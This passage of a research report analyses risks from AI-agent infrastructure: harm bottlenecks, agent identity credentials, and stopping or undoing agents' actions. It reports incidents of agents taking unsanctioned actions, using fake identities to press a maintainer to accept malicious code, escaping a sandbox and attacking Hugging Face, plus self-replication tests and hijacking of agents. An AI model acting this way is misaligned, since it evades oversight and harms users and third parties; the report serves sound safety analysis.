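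## Which obstacles to serious harm the infrastructure removes

How much danger agent infrastructure adds depends on what was preventing the harm before, and this differs from one kind of harm to another. A fraudster whose agent can already use a shop's ordinary pages gains little from a new channel, but an agent that lacks only money could do much more with a payment card.

### Finding the bottleneck

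Most serious harms take several steps, and the bottleneck is the step most likely to fail. Suppose the steps are independent, as in the earlier ten-step example, and an attempt passes one of them with probability *p*. If infrastructure makes that step certain to succeed, then

increase in overall success = 1 / p

If agents already get past an obstacle nine times in ten, removing it makes overall success only about 1.1 times as likely. If they get past it one time in twenty, removing it makes success 20 times as likely. Giving agents a payment card can therefore make one harm much more likely and barely change the likelihood of another.

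| Harm | Bottleneck | What infrastructure changes | Role of infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large accidents by well-meaning agents | Access to something valuable | Supplies the access | Necessary, unless the agent has the same access through a browser |
| Intrusion into computer systems | Skill at breaking in | Adds little skill, but gives an intruder more to use once inside | Mostly irrelevant to breaking in, helpful afterwards |
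| An AI that sustains itself outside human control | Staying in operation, and probably earning enough | Makes money easier to hold and spend | Helpful |
| Mass fraud | Receiving and keeping the money | Creates agents with money that fraudsters can deceive | Helpful |

### Misused and hijacked access

An agent's access can lead to harm in two ways. In misused access, the agent itself does something its owner didn't want, as when OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for $31. In hijacked access, an outsider takes control of the agent and uses its access, as when an attacker got AIxbt to send $100,000 in ether.

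When an agent misuses its access, the skill comes from the model, so a stronger successor can do more harm with the same tools. A hijacker brings their own skill, so even a weak agent is dangerous if it has broad permissions. A stronger successor may be harder to trick, but that is little protection if the hijacker has taken over the computer that normally sends the agent its instructions.

### Accidents need access

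An agent that is trying to do what its owner asked can cause an accident without defeating any safeguard. It can damage only what it can reach, and people usually grant that access themselves. Lobstar Wilde's mistaken tip, for example, was so costly only because its owner had given it so much money.

Better models make fewer mistakes, but owners may respond by trusting them with more. If a serious mistake loses everything within reach, then

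expected loss per task = chance of a serious mistake × value within reach

Suppose a weak agent makes such a mistake once in 1,000 tasks and has access to $500. Its successor makes one in 10,000, so the owner gives it access to $50,000. The expected loss rises from 50 cents per task to $5, even though the new agent is ten times as reliable. There is some evidence that owners behave this way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets.

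In July 2026 the AI Security Institute itself lost control of some agents during a hacking exercise, according to its *Incident Report*. Researchers had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off filters that normally block dangerous use. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible in 9 of those 10, about a fifth of the 43 runs it took part in. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no real-world harm.

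The agents did all this to complete the exercise, which sometimes looked impossible by permitted means because of a faulty instruction. It is hard to call an agent that invents identities well-meaning, but its operators intended no harm. The agents needed only the kind of internet access that people have, not a payment card or a special agent channel. One agent also left behind accounts and instructions for using them, which later agents found and used. The later agents inherited access that nobody had decided to grant them, though it came from another agent rather than through a change of model.

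As part of its remedy, the institute tightened internet controls and added live monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations around October 1, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Other organisations have had similar trouble. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a May 2026 report in which METR documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. METR drew on internal models and information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The 44 cases don't give a rate without the number of tasks the agents performed, but they make the July incident look less like an isolated event.

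### Intrusion and the Binance theft

Breaking into a well-defended computer system takes skill, and models are acquiring it quickly. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Tasks become almost 6 times as long in a year at the newer rate, compared with 2.8 times at the older one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

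Payment cards and shopping protocols don't improve this skill. Tools help somewhat, since the institute once raised a model's success rate on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by improving its instructions and tools. But an attacker can write such tools privately without waiting for a public standard.

Infrastructure matters more once an intruder is inside. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in what Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, called the biggest hack in crypto history. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's own account:

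- In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the hackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.
- In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer. After several interviews he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
- On October 20, they used his computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers.
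- On October 29, they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets. The first four minutes cost Binance 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP.

In June, the engineer went looking for software because he wanted to write code with AI. He clicked a malicious advertisement and got a fake copy of Homebrew, an ordinary programmers' tool, which infected his computer. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were "vibe coding"*, puts much of the blame on his wish to code with AI, but any popular program could have served as bait.

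The AI tool used in October is more relevant. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that this tool was the only new part of the hack. The hackers otherwise relied on familiar techniques, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. He thinks most cybersecurity experts have asked what hackers can do with AI models, but few have asked the same about the AI tools that companies use.

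Segal's claim is about what the hackers needed, and they may have used AI more widely. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. Landymore wonders whether the personal photos and videos that won the second engineer's trust were AI-generated, but this is unconfirmed.

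Binance's tool is a useful case because tool protocols make it easy for thousands of companies to give their own AI tools similar reach. It belonged to one company, though, so it isn't agent infrastructure in the sense of a shared system. Binance's tool helped the hackers get from one employee's computer to two others. Hackers managed that step long before companies had AI tools, so the tool was probably helpful but not necessary. The hackers also didn't have to wait for a better model, because they already had the skill and the company had supplied the access.

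### An AI that sustains itself

A more speculative danger is an AI that keeps itself running with nobody in charge, paying for its own computing and moving elsewhere when someone shuts it down. In *RepliBench*, published by the AI Security Institute in April 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues ran the most detailed official tests of the abilities this would take. They tested five leading models on 20 groups of tasks in four areas: getting money and computing power, getting a copy of the model, running that copy on new machines, and keeping it running there.

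The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a "pass@10" score above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 when the researchers counted only the hardest versions. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a score of 50 percent requires about a 7 percent chance of success on each attempt. A model could pass the threshold while failing more than nine attempts in ten, which would be a serious handicap in the real world if each failure risked attracting attention.

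Models were weak at passing identity checks and at setting up lasting copies of themselves. The AI Security Institute reported in its *RepliBench* announcement that models failed the identity check completely, but it expected newer image-generating models to do substantially better.

Later results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* cover 11 of the 20 groups. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. These success rates can't be compared with the 15 groups out of 20, because they are a different measure on a smaller set. In the third quarter of 2025, the leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at the later stages of copying themselves to new machines and staying there. Those results are more than a year old, and today's models would very likely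 score higher.

These are all simulated component tasks, and the AI Security Institute tested each one separately. It replaced outside services such as payment companies with imitations where it could. A real attempt would have to get through every part in sequence without anyone noticing. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not establish that a model could do this, or that it would try.

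Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) also found the evidence on autonomous replication thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they graded 19 studies by how well each measured what it set out to measure. They gave the evidence on replication their lowest grade, "speculative", because the two relevant studies had conflicting results. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of autonomous replication, and the review covers models only up to mid-2025.

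These results probably understate how much payment infrastructure would help such an AI, because simulated payment is probably much easier than real payment. Models already do best at obtaining money and computing power, so by the 1/*p* formula there is less to gain there than at the later stages. But *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent has no legal identity and so has great difficulty using a bank. It gives AP2 and x402 as examples of how machines might pay without human involvement. AP2 is a poor example, because every purchase under it depends on a user's authorisation and on a company that supplies the payment details. An x402 wallet is a better one, although Circle could freeze the USDC in it.

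To support itself, an AI that can spend money would also need to earn at least enough to cover its running costs. Qu and colleagues find limited evidence that agents can do this for long. On one benchmark of freelance projects, a leading agent completed 2.5 percent to a professional standard, though newer models would probably do better. Even an agent with plenty of money would at first depend on a particular host, or on an account that requires an identity check, and the host could shut it down.

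Paying also isn't the only way to get computing power. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports tests in which models copied themselves by breaking into machines instead of renting them. But a leading model might need specialised hardware, and it would first have to obtain its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The infrastructure therefore helps an AI trying to copy itself, especially a large one that would struggle to run on whatever machines it could break into. It helps little with the later stages, where models did worst.

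### Mass fraud

A large fraud has to reach many people, persuade some of them to pay, and then receive and keep the money. Language models have made the first two steps cheap, so the last step now matters most. Suppose a million scam messages cost $2,000 and one recipient in 10,000 pays $300, for a total of $30,000. If banks and exchanges block or recover all but 5 percent of that, the fraudster keeps $1,500 and loses $500 overall. With free messages the fraudster would make $1,500, but keeping half the victims' money would bring in a profit of $13,000 even if the messages still cost $2,000.

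RepliBench showed a similar imbalance. Models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but their failure on the identity check suggested "significant barriers" to using ordinary banks without human helpers. These barriers are higher for an agent acting alone than for people using one, such as a criminal gang, because those people can be the human helpers.

Agent infrastructure makes it only slightly easier for a fraudster to collect money from victims. A delegated card lets an agent spend its owner's money but doesn't give a fraudster an account for receiving other people's money. A cryptocurrency wallet can receive money without an identity check, but that was true long before x402, and the victim still has to be willing and able to pay in cryptocurrency.

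The larger change is that fraudsters can target agents that have money to spend. A trick might work on only one person in 10,000, but if a million shoppers use agents built on the same model, a trick that fools one agent might work on most of them. The simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built suggests that stronger successors should be harder to trick, so this risk is likely to fall unless fraudsters use better models too. The infrastructure helps fraudsters, but fraud was already widespread without it.

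### Whether thieves need lawful services

One could object that lawful services for agents may give criminals and capable models little that they lack, since those dangerous enough to worry about can steal money, accounts and computing power. The Binance hackers did not need a virtual card with a spending limit. The OpenAI research model that ran short of cryptocurrency used a wallet without permission. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how several models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

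This argument is persuasive for a single large theft, but less so for anything that has to continue for months. Stealing is slow and attracts attention. The Binance hackers worked for five months, and the company caught their first infection. By November 3, others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, roughly 45 percent of what the hackers took. When someone rents a server with a valid payment, the server's owner has no such reason to investigate, so an AI trying to stay in operation would have good reason to prefer renting to stealing.

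A model that is skilled at hacking can still fail at other steps. In the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 lacked the money for a phone number. But having a payment card should matter less as models improve, because a model that can reliably steal a card doesn't need its own.

Another problem with the objection is that lawful access and theft can overlap, since a thief can steal access that someone else granted lawfully. Binance set up its AI tool for its own staff, and the hackers used it. If a company connects its agent to thirty services instead of three, an intruder who takes over the agent may gain access to all thirty. Criminals can therefore benefit from the permissions that honest customers give their agents without ever signing up for an agent service themselves.

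The objection does not apply to accidents. An agent can lose whatever its owner has connected to it without stealing anything or exceeding its permissions. Withholding or limiting access therefore works against accidents even when criminals have other ways to get what they want.

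## Tracing an agent's actions to someone responsible

When an agent loses a customer's money or floods a shop with fake orders, the victim needs to find a person or firm that can be held responsible. Attribution means linking an action to the agent that took it, to facts about that agent and to the people behind it. It also matters to the overhang argument, because a credential that covers a particular model can force someone to decide, when the model is replaced, whether the successor should keep the same access. When the credential covers only an account, the successor inherits both the access and the weak agent's reputation.

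### Four meanings of "agent identity"

"Agent identity" can refer to any of four things, and proof of one is often weak evidence of the others.

| Question | Typical evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which running agent acted? | An ID for that instance | Who runs it |
| Which model and version did it use? | A hash of the model, or a version name from the provider | What the agent has permission to do |
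| Which person or firm is behind it? | A verified account or company registration | Whether they wanted this action |
| What did they authorise? | A signed grant, such as an AP2 mandate | Whether the agent has changed since |

(A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.)

Many organisations can't tell which of their agents took an action. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 21.9 percent of organisations gave agents their own identities. Another 45.6 percent ran agents on shared API keys, and the rest let agents use people's credentials. If ten agents share a key and one of them deletes a database, the log shows only which key was used. If the agent uses an employee's login, the employee looks responsible in the log.

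### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

Chan and colleagues propose three tools for attribution that work together. Identity binding connects an agent to a legal person, such as a human or a company, by first confirming who the person is and then linking them to the agent or to a particular action. Like a car's number plate, the link need not show the person's name to everyone.

Binding also makes it harder for one person to pose as many. Chan and colleagues cite the case of someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts.

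Certification supports claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how capable it is or how much it may do without human approval. It requires a competent issuer and a way to issue, check and revoke certificates. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them, and one study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Some claims are much harder to certify than others. An auditor can list an agent's tools, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the agent will never break a safety rule.

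An agent ID is a unique identifier for one agent instance, and it can include the agent's certificates and a link to the responsible person. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed attaching IDs to something as specific as a single chat session with Claude 3. They thought IDs were most worthwhile for agents that make financial transactions or contact real people. An ID for the instance is more useful to an investigator than one for the model, because thousands of customers may run the same model with different tools. The investigator can also use it to connect incidents at several shops, or to link sub-agents to the agent that created them. An IP address is less reliable for this because it can change and several users may share it.

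### A delegated order, step by step

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, designed a credential that covers most of these questions by extending the system behind "log in with Google" buttons. In their design, an order for roses could work like this:

1. The owner logs in to an identity provider, a company that vouches for people to other websites, and gets a user token.
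2. The owner registers the agent with the same provider, which gives the agent a token of its own. This token contains a unique identifier and can also describe the agent's abilities and limits.
3. The owner signs a delegation token. It contains hashes of the other two tokens, a scope ("flowers, up to $50"), an expiry time and an address where a shop can check whether the owner has revoked it.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the florist.
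5. The florist's server checks the signatures, the hashes, the expiry time and the revocation address, and confirms that the order is within the scope.
6. The florist logs the order with the tokens. The delegation token can also include an address to which the florist sends a record for the owner.

If a dispute follows, the florist has evidence that this owner let this agent place this kind of order. The agent's own software should keep a log too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the agent's inputs, tool calls and results in a form that reveals tampering. One way is to put a hash of each entry into the next, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link.

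Separate tokens for the user and the agent can prevent mistakes as well as settle disputes. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a patient portal as the doctor. The portal gives the agent a video assessment, but the agent handles only text, so it suggests a diagnosis from the written notes alone. An agent token that listed this limit would have let the portal ask for a human to review the video.

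The scope is harder to write when the task is less specific than buying roses. South and colleagues suggest that the owner describe the limits in plain language and that a model turn them into formal rules, which the owner can then correct. Ordinary software enforces the rules, so an attacker who tricks the agent still can't get past them.

The chain becomes hard to follow when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose the owner's agent hires a price-comparison agent, which hires another to search foreign shops. Each agent should get narrower permissions than the one that hired it, but Otsuka and colleagues find that no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised an action three or four steps down the chain.

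### Signed web traffic

A website's operator may only want to know whether today's visitor is the same agent that visited yesterday. For this purpose, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, is working on a protocol called Web Bot Auth. Employees of Cloudflare and Google wrote the September 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). An agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address, so the website can fetch the public key and check the signature.

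A valid signature shows that the sender had a key published at that address, but not who runs the agent, whether the agent means well or whether anyone authorised the request. A minimal signature covers only the name of the website, so someone who copies one request could use its signature for any other page on that site until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours and lets agents sign more of the request.

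OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs all its outgoing web requests, and Cloudflare checks signatures on behalf of websites. There seem to be no public figures for how much agent traffic is signed. Adoption by two large companies is promising, but neither company needs individual shops to change anything, since Cloudflare can check signatures for the sites it serves. South and colleagues' design requires each shop to support a new kind of token.

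### Registries on a blockchain

The ERC-8004 standard defines registries of identities, ratings and independent checks, which are meant to let agents decide whom to trust without relying on a company. Each identity is a digital token that its owner can transfer to someone else. The token points to a file that describes the agent, and the owner can edit or replace the file.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 until May 13.

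| Blockchain | Registered agents | Agents with a valid file that lists a service | Reviewers who appear to be coordinated fakes | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

So only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registrations had a valid file and a listed service, and even those agents may not have had customers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study that also found many registrations but little activity.

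The ratings are easy to manipulate. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, one more rating *v* moves the mean to any target *t* when

v = (n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean down to zero, and the registry would accept it. The median cost of submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

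The standard includes a warning against averaging everyone's ratings, and users are meant to choose reviewers they trust. But according to *AgentValve* (2026), more than 98 percent of the ratings include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, so users have little basis for choosing. Using the median would limit the effect of a single absurd rating, but not of thousands of fake reviewers. The registry for independent checks, which could have supported certification, wasn't yet running on any of the three blockchains in May.

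An ERC-8004 identity does not necessarily name a person either, because it belongs to a wallet address. This fits Hodge's finding that nobody can easily say who is responsible for an agent's payment.

### Whether the credential survives a new model

Suppose a firm replaces the model in a registered agent with a much stronger one. Under ERC-8004, the agent's identity and ratings stay the same, and the owner decides whether to update the description. Under Web Bot Auth, the upgraded agent can sign with the same key, because no required field names the model. In South and colleagues' design, whether the owner's delegation still works depends on what the agent's token contains. If the token names the model, an honest operator needs a new token, and the hash in the delegation no longer matches. If the token contains only an identifier, the delegation still works.

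Otsuka and colleagues conclude that current methods authenticate a container, such as a token or certificate, and not the model inside it. They describe one proposal that puts a hash of the model into the agent's ID, so that any change to the model, however small, invalidates the ID. Each change therefore also breaks the link to the agent's earlier conduct. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) add in *Governable Individuals* that if a robot learns as it works, the first thing it learned would invalidate its ID.

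Some designs deliberately keep the credential valid after an upgrade. In *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a robot's identity and the operator's certificate stay the same when its existing skills are upgraded, because such upgrades are its most frequent kind of change. That is convenient if the new version grips objects slightly better, but replacing a weak agent with its successor is a much larger change. Qin and colleagues let a robot keep learning under the same identity but require the operator's signature before it can gain new authority or use a different supplier's model.

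*Anumati* (2026) lets each service decide how strictly to treat changes to an agent. The agent's record includes a hash of its model name, tools and settings, and when the hash changes, the agent must review its agreement to the service's rules. A financial service can require a fresh agreement after any change, while a low-risk service can be more lenient.

The best arrangement is probably to give each agent a permanent ID and a certificate that expires. Investigators could then follow the agent's history through a change of model, but the old model's test results wouldn't count for the new one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, with a stable identity record and narrow, short-lived authority, and lists a change of model as one reason to revoke a credential.

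### How certification could lapse, and what it would cost

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a certificate with an expiry date and a machine-readable list of changes that void it early. These include giving the agent more consequential actions, removing a critical control, and changing the model in a way that could alter the tested behaviour.

For example, a bank might use an agent that sorts fraud alerts and can freeze accounts. When the bank installs a successor, the agent's certificate becomes void. The bank's systems check the certificate before each freeze, so they refuse the successor's requests until the bank tests the new model and issues a new certificate under the same ID. The third premise of the overhang argument, that successors inherit access without anyone making a new decision, would no longer hold for freezing accounts.

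The cost can be large because many agents may share one platform. In this scheme, a significant change to the platform voids the certificate of every agent built on it. If each agent needs a shared test of the platform and a separate test of its own, then

annual cost = updates per year × (shared test + number of agents × separate test)

Suppose a firm has 200 agents and changes its model six times a year. Testing each agent from scratch for $2,000 would cost $2.4 million a year. If one shared test of each new model costs $50,000 and each agent then needs only a $200 check, the total falls to $540,000. A small firm with one agent would pay $12,000 a year to test it from scratch, but about $301,000 if it had to pay for the shared test itself. This is a good reason for the model's developer to run the shared test once for all its customers. Bengio and colleagues already propose that model developers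 provide evidence of a model's capabilities and announce significant changes, so that firms know when to certify an agent again.

An agent with a void certificate also does less work while it waits for tests, so a firm may put off installing an update that fixes a security hole. A grace period would solve that problem, but it would also let a much stronger model work uncertified until the period ended.

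Operators may also not know that the model has changed. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports that on September 10 a provider retired one model and began sending its requests to a successor under the old name, with no change visible to the caller. A log that recorded only the name would have shown the same model before and after. The paper recommends logging the identifier of the model that handled each request, though customers still have to trust the provider to report it correctly.

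A firm that rents access to a model can't compute a hash of it either, because it never has the file. Some processors can prove which code they are running in a protected area, and a provider could use this to let customers check the model. Testing the agent's behaviour is a poor substitute. Qin and colleagues found that their own tests could not distinguish two leading models. For now, a certificate that lapses when the model changes depends on honest reports from operators and providers. Audits could make those reports more reliable, but an outside service usually can't verify them by itself.

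### Privacy

A log of everything an agent does could reveal where its owner shops, banks and seeks medical advice. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers who obtained such logs could pick out valuable agents to target and plant malicious instructions on the websites those agents visit most. Less anonymity could also expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers.

One remedy is for an intermediary to hold the owner's name and disclose it only under legal process, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The florist would then learn only that a real person is responsible. Some credentials also let the owner disclose one fact at a time, such as being old enough to buy wine, without giving a name or date of birth.

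These measures hide names better than patterns of activity. Otsuka and colleagues point out that each check leaves a record of when it took place and who asked for it. Together, those records can reveal what an organisation's agents do, even if nobody sees the contents of a credential. Investigators need to link events to trace harm, but linking them reduces privacy. No current framework fully provides both traceability and privacy.

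The intermediary also gains power. Chan, Ezell and colleagues listed concentration of power among the concerns about measures to make agents more visible. The concern is stronger if everyone must use the same registry. Bengio and colleagues report that a 2026 guide from China's internet regulator calls for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and certification. A central registry is easier to check than a dozen private ones, but it gives whoever runs it more control over who may operate an agent.

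Disclosing identities under legal process is a reasonable compromise for agents that spend money, since banks already know their customers' names. It is harder to justify for an agent that helps someone read or publish political opinions. Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding won't suit every use.

### Stolen and rented identities

A thief who copies an ordinary access token can use it until it expires or someone revokes it. A safer token works only with a fresh signature from the agent's private key, so copying the token is not enough. Google Cloud also ties an agent's credentials to the environment where the agent runs, so they don't work elsewhere.

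Neither measure helps if an attacker takes over the agent. Every check still passes because the right agent is making the request with the right key. Hundreds of copies of an agent can also share one identity, and they could vote or leave reviews as if they were separate customers.

Renting credentials is harder to prevent because the registered owner cooperates. Someone could pass an identity check and then let a fraudster use the credential for a fee. Investigators would at least have a person to question. The risk of liability should deter people with something to lose, but it would be less effective on someone who is desperate for money or doesn't understand the arrangement. GPT-4 persuaded a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA in 2023, and a more capable model might persuade someone to register an agent.

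### Small developers

Strict identity requirements may exclude people who are honest but poor. Otsuka and colleagues argue that a company with a compliance team can manage credentials easily, while a hobbyist or a small open-source project often can't. A rule that blocks every agent without approved credentials therefore partly favors larger organizations. Employees whose agents don't qualify may also keep using them through unlogged channels.

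Applying stricter requirements only to riskier tasks would reduce this problem. A signature under Web Bot Auth needs only a key and a web address, and the developer doesn't have to register with each site. That should be enough for an agent that compares flower prices. A shop or bank could ask for a verified owner before a large payment, and for certification before an agent manages other people's money. Repeated certification would still favour large firms, but fewer small developers would have to pay for it.

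### Agents that never register

A criminal has no reason to register an agent under a real name. The usual reply is that services can refuse agents that don't identify themselves. Under Web Bot Auth, for example, a website can answer an unsigned request with "403 Forbidden" and ask for a signature. Chan and colleagues compare this to browsers that warn users about websites without a secure connection. The warnings give most honest sites a reason to set one up, which makes the remaining sites easier to notice.

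Refusing visitors without IDs works best where every visitor is software. An MCP server or a seller that takes x402 payments could require an ID from every visitor. A public website also serves people and older programs that have no IDs, and an agent that works through an ordinary browser is hard to tell apart from them. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a way to fingerprint web agents and attribute their traffic, but a criminal would try to avoid leaving a recognisable fingerprint.

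Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could help oversee large deployments that no ordinary provider controls, since even an unregistered agent needs computers to run on. This oversight would miss an agent small enough to run on a home computer.

A service can also avoid having to recognise agents by asking everyone for identification before a risky action, as banks do when someone opens an account. An unregistered agent then gains nothing by posing as a human customer, unless it can steal or rent a human identity. The florist could reasonably do this for a $5,000 wedding order, but customers asked for identification to buy a $35 bouquet would probably go elsewhere.

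## Stopping agents and undoing what they did

After harm has been traced to an agent, someone still has to stop the agent (interruption) and reverse or make good what it has already done (rollback). Being able to do one doesn't guarantee being able to do the other. Suppose a firm's agent is sending customers the wrong invoices. The firm has to switch the agent off to prevent more wrong invoices, and it also has to cancel the ones already sent.

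A successor's inherited access would be much less dangerous if its operator could reliably stop it early and undo what it had done, so the overhang argument depends partly on how well people can do both.

### What people can undo

Actions differ in how completely someone can repair them:

- Reversible actions leave nothing behind once someone undoes them. If an agent renames a folder, its owner can change the name back.
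- Compensable actions have effects that someone can make good but not erase. If an agent orders 50 bouquets instead of 5, the florist can refund the other 45 but has already cut the flowers.
- Irreversible actions have effects that nobody can take back. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the stranger can keep a copy whatever the firm does next.

Chan and colleagues point out that no rollback can undo physical harm from a robot that an agent controls, and they suggest prevention or compensation instead. Compensation may be enough when the robot dents a car, but not when it permanently injures someone.

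Actions also get harder to undo as time passes, so the longer an agent runs, the fewer of its actions anyone can still reverse. A bank can cancel a card payment before it settles, but afterwards the money has to come back as a refund. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) notes that an x402 payment for an exact amount is final once the blockchain executes it, and any refund is a separate payment.

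### Who can stop an agent

| Who | What they can do | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Halt the model's output or withdraw the model | Seconds to hours | Anything the agent has already set going, and the same agent on another model |
| Operator | Shut down the agent or disconnect its tools | Seconds, if the controls work | Payments and messages already sent |
| Credential issuer | Revoke the agent's tokens | At once where services check for revocation, otherwise when the token expires | Access through other credentials |
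| Tool server | Refuse the agent's calls | From the next call | The agent's other tools |
| Payment intermediary | Decline or hold payments | From the next payment | Everything that costs nothing |

These times are approximate and cover only carrying out a decision. Someone has to notice the problem first, and those who do often can't stop the agent. A florist who gets 300 fake orders can refuse to take more, but only the agent's operator or model provider can shut the agent down, and they may not know about the orders. Chan and colleagues propose systems that would let people and other agents report such incidents. Reports would be especially useful for agents that run on someone's own computer, where no intermediary can monitor them. But attackers could file false reports to distract regulators.

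A service that gives agents their own channel can close it in an emergency and keep its ordinary pages open for people. Chan and colleagues suggest doing this if a malicious message is spreading from agent to agent. Closing the channel would not stop agents that use the ordinary pages.

Reid and colleagues argue that the available controls depend on who governs the agents. A firm that runs every agent in a system can stop them all. When several firms' agents share a marketplace, each firm directly controls only its own agents, and any further control depends on the rules the firms have agreed on. On the open internet, no central authority can stop everyone's agents.

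Stopping an agent can do damage. For example, an agent moving stock records between two databases might be stopped after it has deleted the old entries but before it has written the new ones. The operator therefore needs a way to pause an agent at a safe point as well as a way to stop it immediately.

### How long a halt takes

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training sandbox that should have had no internet access used a gap in the network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

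In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster, central system of the same name that now tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure. The system halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. If Control Room itself fails, model output also stops.

If that system had been in place in September, and staff had used it as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the agent would have had access for about 16 minutes instead of more than 160. Noticing the problem would have taken almost all of those 16 minutes, and a faster switch doesn't shorten that time.

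The 35-second figure applies to research jobs, not to customers' agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* outlines separate safeguards for those agents. Stopping a model's output also doesn't stop what the agent has already started, such as the pyramid scheme Marino and Juels describe.

### Withdrawing a whole model

Governments can also order a provider to cut off a model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It did this late the same day (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The company's other models kept working, according to AlternativeTo's *Anthropic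 disables all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model access*. About three weeks later the government lifted the controls and, according to DW, Anthropic said Fable 5 would return the next day.

A provider can therefore withdraw a model worldwide within a day, but the withdrawal may affect far more people than intended. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI companies should now consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would let a provider cut off fewer users next time.

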